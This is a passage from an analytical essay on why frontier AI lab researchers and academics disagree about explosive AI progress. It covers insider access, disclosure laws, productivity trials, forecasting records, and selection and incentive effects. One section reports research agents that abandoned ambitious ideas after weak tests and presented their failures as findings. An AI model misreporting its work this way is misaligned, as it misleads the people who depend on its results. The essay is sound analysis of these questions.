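Academics can test released models, and they can examine and modify open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If insiders are another six weeks ahead of the public, someone who uses only open models is about five and a half months behind insiders. At Anthropic's rate of doubling, insiders' models could handle tasks about two and a half times as long as open models can.

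Cost is probably a greater obstacle. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure would be $1.75 million a year. These sums don't include the computing power needed for experiments. A doctoral student with an ordinary research budget can try the same agents but can't keep many of them working all day.

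Some university groups could afford the $18,000 to run a study similar to the weak-supervisor experiment on small models. They would struggle to discover that its result did not transfer cleanly to commercial models, because that takes a model of commercial size and the computing power to train it. This failure to transfer cleanly is more relevant to explosive progress than the experiment's success, since automated researchers would depend on small experiments to find improvements for large models.

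Academics take AI's effects seriously despite their limited access. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that the use of AI models has grown nearly exponentially for more than a decade in almost all fields of science. The research group agrees with lab leaders that AI is transforming science, but is "cautiously ambivalent" about how large the change will be.

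### What do companies have to reveal?

Academics could learn more if governments required companies to report how they use AI internally. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as of January 2026 and found that internal systems could escape proper oversight under all four.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use most explicitly. Both require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal systems and to send regulators a summary every quarter. These summaries are confidential and don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. Companies must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" internally, a term neither law defines. They don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to someone outside the company.

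The New York law also requires developers to register. Regulators there will know which companies to question, but not which systems those companies run internally.

Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act probably covers a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial research, because the law includes systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. In the United States, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request code, training data and the model itself. Officials would have to know which company to ask, though, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only to models released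 outside the company.

What a company reports about its systems can also go out of date. A company might assess an internal system in January, then train it further on its own code and give it new tools throughout February. By March, staff could be working with a considerably more capable system, and the company might not have reported any change if it judged each step too small to matter. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site with continuous access to monitoring data.

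Even if companies fully complied with the state laws, most of the dispute about explosive growth would remain unresolved. The laws concern catastrophic risk, so the summaries they require need not show how a company divides its computing power or how often results from its small experiments fail to hold at full scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies should measure.

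### How much of the gap could access explain?

Some of the interview evidence fits this explanation. Interviewees at other companies and nonprofits, who also couldn't see inside a frontier lab, mostly expected major obstacles too. One former lab researcher attributed much of the difference to seeing rapid progress first-hand. Lab staff remember the objections people raised two or four years earlier and have seen them turn out to be false.

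But insiders disagree despite their access. The company researchers Forethought interviewed differed widely over how much full automation would speed up progress. OpenAI's researchers can't read Anthropic's logs, so each company's staff rely largely on public information about the other. Experience also varies within a company. Heavy users at OpenAI consume more than ten times as much AI as the median researcher, and the restrictions on Astra limited where staff could use the newest model. A lab employee who seldom uses agents may know less about them than a professor who works with released models every day.

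Inside access is most useful for judging how close AI is to automating research, the question on which the interviews found the clearest difference between the groups. A professor who doubts that AI can run an experiment lasting several days might change their mind after reading a lab's internal logs. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can give AI the judgement to choose research problems. Companies also have better data than outsiders on past returns to research, but none has observed what happens when its research workforce becomes a thousand times larger. Someone who accepts that AI will automate research but expects r to stay below 1 could read the same logs and still doubt an explosion.

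## Does working inside a lab make a researcher's judgement more accurate?

Some lab researchers think experience has made them better judges of AI progress than people at universities. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the labs had watched earlier objections fail, and a current lab researcher called academics "less clued in" than many politicians and members of the public.

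The published excerpts don't list the objections that failed, so readers can't tell how many others held up. People may also remember their opponents' mistakes better than their own. Academics in the same study pointed to decades of AI promises that weren't kept.

One test of the lab researchers' claim is whether people who work with AI know how much it helps them. Another is whose forecasts came true.

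### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Experienced software developers have badly misjudged how AI affects their own productivity. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

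The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even if AI slowed them down by only 2%, their impression was wrong by more than 20 percentage points. They made this mistake even though they knew their projects well and had just done the work themselves. They had only moderate experience with AI tools, though, and those tools are now far out of date.

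METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

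METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they did not submit some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

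An experiment can miss a real benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 15 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the experiment shows no saving. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

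The second experiment's results don't compare the time each developer saved with the time they thought they had saved, so they don't show whether developers have become better judges of AI since the first trial or still overestimate it by just as much.

A survey by METR (2026) suggests that people's answers depend partly on what they know about this problem. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value when people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, such as making an elaborate interactive chart.

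METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the first trial. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the increase in value.

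Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were doing different tasks, so both results could be right. The survey sample included 129 academics and doctoral students but no separate group of frontier lab staff. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR recommends repeating the survey inside major AI companies.

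The judgement of Anthropic's staff can be checked at least indirectly. In METR's July note on the company's code output, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would be about 2.8 times as high (the square root of eight) under a standard economic formula.

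AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a value from the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about twofold. His best guess is 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree.

Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain in the company's poll, while Kwa's basic estimate is 2.8, which suggests that they overestimate it. But Kwa's calculation leaves out any help with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise to 3.2. The staff may therefore overestimate their gain, but they probably haven't mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up, as the open-source developers did.

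### When activity grows faster than results

People can count their own output correctly and still give AI too much credit for it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%.

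AI caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Even by their main estimate, a developer who credited AI with the whole increase would have overstated its effect more than twofold.

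The amount of AI that people use is an even worse guide. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Each reviewer handled twice as many changes, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure the value of the additional code.

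One of their results supports the lab researchers. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and after nine months their output had roughly doubled. Practice may not explain all of this growth, because productive people may choose to use AI more. Still, a lab researcher who has worked with agents every day for a year may really benefit much more than a professor who tries them occasionally. Each could then be right about how much AI helps their own work but misjudge how much it helps the other's.

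In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the benefit of AI tools is smaller for finished software than for the code itself. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The effects were largest for developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work on their own.

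| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

A developer who judges AI by how much code it produces will think it far more useful than one who counts releases. Demirer and colleagues think people delay the later stages of development because they still have to review the code and prepare it for release. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

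The study provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use, and the loss may be smaller inside a lab. A better training method is useful as soon as colleagues adopt it, without a public release. But researchers still have to work out whether the method is better, which takes experiments and judgement.

### Can agents finish a research project?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from the data a model was built to handle.

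The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments on graphics chips. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and they also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

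Both agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own. They soon gave up on the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It made many of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

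A lab researcher who sees an agent complete hundreds of experiments has good reason to think that AI can do research engineering. But only an expert in the subject would notice that the experiments have barely answered the research question. If lab staff mainly notice how much work agents complete, they may think AI is closer to automating research than it is.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. Anthropic's own staff may have better tools than the ones tested.

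Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much progress at the labs depends on open-ended research. An Anthropic researcher could accept their results and still expect rapid progress from agents that improve well-defined measures, such as the speed of training.

Before sharing any results, the study's leaders asked twelve of their coauthors to predict them. Not everyone answered every question.

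| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would the original authors recommend accepting a paper, at least weakly? | Median chance of 30% | No |
| Would the agents find anything of interest to the original authors? | Median chance of 60% | Yes, minor findings |
| Would the agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would the agents get stuck in errors they could not fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | No, apart from one bug |
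| Would the agents pick out favourable results? | 7 of 11 said yes | No sign of it |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about engineering and honesty but right about research judgement. So some objections to AI's abilities fail, as the former lab researcher said, while others hold up. People who use research agents at a lab every day might have known that the agents could fix most of their own errors. But none of the study's authors lists a frontier lab as an employer, so the survey can't show whether lab staff would have predicted the results better.

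### Has anyone tested lab staff?

None of these studies tested whether frontier lab staff correctly judge how much AI helps them. The closest randomised trial comes from Google, whose parent company also owns Google DeepMind. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) had 96 Google software engineers complete a complex programming task. Three AI features cut the time they needed by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The engineers used tools from summer 2024 for ordinary software work, not AI research.

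Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. If the models' estimates are roughly right, some of the people who build Codex gain a great deal from AI. But the analysis didn't measure how much the contributors thought AI helped them, so it doesn't show whether they judged that help correctly.

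### Whose forecasts came true?

A forecast is a fair test only if someone recorded it before the result and anyone can now check it. The table applies this rule to numerical forecasts from two surveys. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts, who answered in late 2025. The rest come from a survey by the publication AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed those forecasts with AI Digest and Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project.

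| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems) | 14% | At least 33% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
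| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The LEAP experts made the 14% forecast for 2026. Their miss is smaller than it looks because the test had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems.

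Forecasters had made this kind of mistake before. In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The institute published one median for the whole panel, including lab employees, so these misses cannot be attributed to academics in particular.

The AI Digest respondents were more optimistic about AI than most people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for AI research tasks and mathematics, too low for cybersecurity and company revenue, and too high for fixing software and public concern. The two surveys covered different tests and took place a year apart, so the results don't show that optimists forecast better than LEAP's experts.

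The AI Digest survey allows a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same questions. People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Predictions by well-known people

By the same rule, the best-known predictions from lab leaders can't yet be counted as right or wrong. Dario Amodei's prediction runs until the end of 2027, Jack Clark's until the end of 2028 and Sam Altman's until January 2029, and Demis Hassabis gave a range that starts in 2030.

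Academic sceptics' predictions are even harder to score, because many have no deadline. Mark Riedl, for example, complained about hype but gave no date by which he could be proved wrong. The sceptical doctoral student whom Field and colleagues quote did give a rough deadline, which falls in autumn 2027, but it was for an optimistic prediction about more efficient training.

A lab researcher in the same study nearly made a testable forecast. The researcher thought it might take five more doublings before AI could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If each doubling takes four months, as Anthropic has reported, AI would reach that point in spring 2027.

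The main prediction of *AI 2027*, that AI will take over AI research during 2027, cannot be checked yet either. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something like the worldview behind *AI 2027*, and about half of the survey's questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The accurate median forecasts for some of those benchmarks fit that worldview, but they also fit slower scenarios, because benchmark scores can rise quickly without AI taking over the research.

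### What one good year can and can't show

We can't use these scores to compare lab staff with academics, because neither survey broke them down by employer. Almost three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but Epoch AI compared their accuracy by when they expected human-level machines, not by where they worked.

Even if lab staff scored better over one year, the reason might only be that they heard the news first. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened, and it jumped to 24% after OpenAI's o3 model. An OpenAI employee who had seen o3's results before the announcement would have had a large advantage on that question. Early access is a real benefit of working at a lab, but a better score gained this way would not be evidence that the employee judges public information well.

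Predicting benchmark scores accurately a year ahead is also weak evidence that a researcher is right about an explosion. While people still do much of the research, someone who thinks r is 0.7 and someone who thinks it is 1.4 can expect nearly the same scores next year. Their forecasts would differ sharply only after AI had taken over most of the work.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards such AI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Lifland and Erdil could both have predicted the 2025 RE-Bench result exactly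 and still disagreed by decades about when AI will match people.

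## Do selection, incentives and academic culture explain the gap?

Lab researchers might expect faster progress than academics even if both groups had seen the same evidence. People who already expect explosive progress may choose to work in labs. Each workplace may also reward certain opinions, and coworkers may treat the subject as normal or embarrassing. Interviewees mentioned all these possibilities to Field and colleagues, but they were giving their impressions, often of places where they didn't work.

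### Do believers join the labs?

Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. This alone could produce a large gap, even if nobody learned anything or changed their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new AI graduates expect an explosion, and 40% of them join frontier labs, compared with 10% of the other 700. The labs then hire 120 believers and 70 others, so 63% of their new staff expect an explosion, compared with 22% of the graduates who went elsewhere. If only 15% of the believers join, the shares are 39% and 29%, a gap that most surveys so far would have missed.

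Beliefs do seem to influence careers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that many prominent researchers in AI alignment (making AI act as people intend) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. Those writings discuss recursive self-improvement, so these researchers encountered the argument before they joined the field. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, describes how beliefs can also steer people away from universities. Someone who expects AI to take off within two years, which is less time than a doctorate takes, may not want to stand around writing papers.

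But people also join labs for reasons unrelated to explosive AI progress. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the interview study, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Sceptics also want money and computers, and the more of them join labs, the less selection can explain the gap.

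Selection continues after hiring. Some sceptics may leave because they tire of talk of superintelligence, but some of the strongest believers leave because they think the companies are dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, expects superintelligence in 2027. When people like him leave, the staff who remain are slightly less convinced on average.

Those who remain also disagree with one another. According to *AI #191*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by 2027. Such a discovery wouldn't amount to explosive progress, though, and Anthropic's staff could disagree about it and still be far more optimistic than professors.

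To test the selection explanation, researchers need to know what lab staff believed before they joined. Field and colleagues asked people what brought them to their research, but don't report whether the lab researchers already expected explosive AI progress when they were hired.

Selection also affects how much weight to give the number of people who hold a view. If many of the 1,224 employees who signed the statement about automating AI research joined a lab because they already thought automation was close, their signatures are not 1,224 independent judgements based on what they saw inside. They may still be right, since someone who correctly predicted in 2019 how capable larger models would become had a good reason to join OpenAI.

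### Who gains from bold claims, and who from doubt?

Lab employees who own shares in their company get richer if investors think it will soon have automated researchers. Some of the more sceptical interviewees argued that labs exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than reviewers. Romero (2025), in *On the Psychology of AI People*, considers the view that lab staff also want to attract the public, governments and new recruits. He thinks marketing plays a part in statements such as Jack Clark's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature", but doubts it is the main reason.

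Some direct evidence suggests that a lab filters what its staff publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. Another account in the same article describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and says this influenced which projects researchers chose. thezvi's *AI #192* noted that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Outsiders who rely on company publications may therefore get a misleading impression of what employees think. Filtering can't explain the interviews as easily, because the participants spoke anonymously.

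If lab researchers exaggerate for an audience, they should sound more cautious in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed frontier lab researchers off the record for about an hour each, and described the results to Qureshi on a podcast in June 2026. Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all said they had no idea, and most added that it was a scary time and that few jobs might be left. Because they were speaking off the record, they gained nothing from investors by saying this. Sun's interviewees were friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a representative sample, and AI could destroy many jobs without explosive progress. But her interviews are hard to reconcile with the idea that lab researchers only pretend to expect drastic change.

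Money can also influence what people sincerely believe. Sun found that some researchers want to secure their own future in case AI turns everyone else into a "permanent underclass". They took the job partly because they expected rapid progress, and they would find it uncomfortable to conclude they were wrong. But lab researchers also have reasons to hope that an explosion won't happen. An automated researcher could replace them, and the loss of jobs or human relevance came up in six of the 25 interviews.

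Academics have incentives too. If larger versions of current systems are enough to automate AI research, a handful of companies will do most of the important work, and a professor's expertise in other methods may lose much of its value. But universities might provide the fundamental breakthrough if AI still needs one. Criticism can also improve an academic's reputation. One professor said of universities that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

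These incentives may be changing, though. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" that attracts plenty of students. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, some of it at universities. An academic can now build a career on taking explosive AI progress seriously, so we can't predict which side a professor will take from incentives alone.

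### Do warnings and resignations show that people mean it?

Some of the people with the most to gain from fast progress have asked for it to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown. Dario Amodei did the same on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman agreed, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. A company gives up little by making such a call if it only has to slow down when its rivals do, and talk of dangerously powerful technology can still impress investors. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop.

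Resignations are harder to dismiss as marketing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in early September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He almost certainly meant what he said, but his is a single case.

People who stay may be just as sincere. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk of extinction. He adds that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems.

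Nanda was speaking on frominside.ai, where the nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and Irving compares it to a coin toss. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them.

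The interviews do not show that lab staff are more worried than other researchers. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, the same as Nanda's minimum, and their mean was 18%. Someone can also fear extinction without expecting explosive progress, since AI could become dangerous gradually.

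Paul Christiano, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's board, predicts much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants companies to hold progress back and thinks labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which a board member who only wanted to raise OpenAI's valuation would be unlikely to recommend.

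Some academics are equally hard to fit into simple stories about universities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, were also interviewed for a collection introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The interviews followed the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and much talk of an AI bubble, but Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell were still worried. They can't be repeating the prevailing opinion in universities if that opinion is as sceptical as the interviewees said. But famous scientists can survive ridicule that might end a doctoral student's career, so many quieter academics could agree with them.

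### What do colleagues treat as normal?

A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that company leaders bring up worries about self-improving AI themselves and encourage staff to think about them. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser describes a "general lab belief", heard at a conference of about 350 AI insiders in Berkeley, that there are no barriers to human-level AI because current methods will keep improving, new ones will keep arriving, and companies will overcome shortages of computing power. Pariser calls this "a bit maximalist". A new employee who hears this belief every day from successful colleagues may come to share it without seeing any new evidence.

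Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, used for people who supposedly would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. That stigma could make lab employees more willing to predict rapid progress than to argue for slowing it down.

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and worries about existential risk more generally, as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Interviewees also mentioned decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and a peer review system that rewards criticism.

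Academics had good reason for this attitude, because for most of the field's history, anyone who doubted predictions of human-level AI within a decade was right. But that record comes from a time when no machine could do much AI research, and it is much less informative now that AI writes most of the code at one leading company. If academics keep quiet mainly to avoid ridicule, they should sound less sceptical in surveys that publish only combined results. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers who responded gave the argument for explosive progress at least a roughly even chance of being right. This fits the prediction, although the respondents also included industry researchers.

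Some academics may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, after emailing 1,090 people. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so some answers bear on whether AI could automate AI research. The survey also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their other goals are. Seventy percent of the academics had never heard of it or knew only the name.

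The people who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Field concludes that researchers who worry about AI need to explain the basic concepts better. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to knowledge as well as the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the survey had taken part in the same fellowship programme on AI risk, which was unlikely to attract people who dismissed the subject.

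Field also asked people how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to three of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

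Industry staff were about as doubtful as academics that existing methods could produce AGI, and the safety researchers disagreed with both. So working for a company doesn't seem to be enough to make someone expect rapid progress. If many of the lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed came through MATS, the AI safety programme, the reported gap between labs and universities might partly be a gap between the AI safety community and everyone else. The survey can't confirm this, because its averages suggest that only about 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers answered these questions, and perhaps few of the 14 worked at a frontier lab.

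### Does it matter where people live?

Participants who knew the Chinese AI community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that when he discussed it on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people still thought it was years away. After weeks of interviews in China, Sun concluded that people there embraced AI out of "techno-determinist pragmatism" rather than optimism, meaning roughly that they think the technology is coming anyway and want to use it. These are two people's impressions of a very large country, but they are consistent with each other.

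European participants also saw more scepticism at home than in Silicon Valley, but location can't explain the whole gap. The sceptical doctoral student whom Field and colleagues quote was at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so comparing its staff there with London professors would show whether a gap remains when both groups live in the same place.

If the two sides disagree mostly because they rarely meet, they should agree more when they talk. At the Berkeley conference, Pariser watched a discussion between Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will adopt slowly. Both thought AI might advance rapidly in the short term.

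Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, likewise expected a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil but found they agreed about a lot. Kokotajlo thinks there is an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, but they don't consider this a huge difference. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much earlier than his old estimate of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, though the two estimates may not be of quite the same thing. None of these conversations compared current lab staff with academics, and people who agree to a public discussion may be unusually willing to find common ground.

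### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) drew partly on his research into nuclear missile guidance to describe how confidence in a technology varies with people's distance from it. People who produce knowledge about a technology remain somewhat uncertain, because they know how many doubtful judgements went into that knowledge. People who are committed to the technology but only use that knowledge tend to be the most certain. Those who feel alienated from the technology, or prefer a rival one, are the most doubtful. Trust therefore does not simply rise with closeness to a technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a dip, or trough.

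At first sight, the model puts lab researchers among the producers, executives and investors among the committed users, and academics who favour other methods among the distant doubters. Executives should then be the most certain, which fits their bold forecasts and the doubts that several lab researchers expressed in interviews. The model also predicts that lab researchers will be more confident than these academics, so a gap between the two groups would appear whichever was right.

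However, how lab researchers are classified depends on the question. They produce knowledge about how to train models, but economists and forecasters produced most of the published estimates of whether progress would accelerate after automation. Those forecasters call their evidence preliminary and shaky. An engineer who has read their work and is trying to build an automated researcher is a committed user of it. If MacKenzie is right, that engineer could be suitably cautious about what today's models can do but too confident about an explosion. To test this, someone would have to ask lab engineers and economists for probabilities on the same question.

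The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the certainty trough after observing and interviewing climate modellers. She found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, because people at many sites contributed to the models. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings. Both problems arise in AI labs, where researchers use the current model to build the next one. These researchers know a lot about how the current model was made, but an outside expert may notice weaknesses in its research sooner.

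### Why a motive doesn't make a belief false

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind says in her frominside.ai interview that people should absolutely distrust what she says, because the lab pays her. How much they should discount her opinion depends on whether she would have said the same thing if the facts were different.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that automating AI research would cause an explosion, and a lab researcher says that it would. If such researchers would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the listener should raise the estimate to about 56%. If salaries and colleagues would lead them to say it 90% of the time either way, the statement carries no information, and the listener should stay at 30%. The listener should go below 30% only with evidence against an explosion, such as good measurements showing that returns to research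 effort are too low for one, and the researcher's motive is not such evidence.

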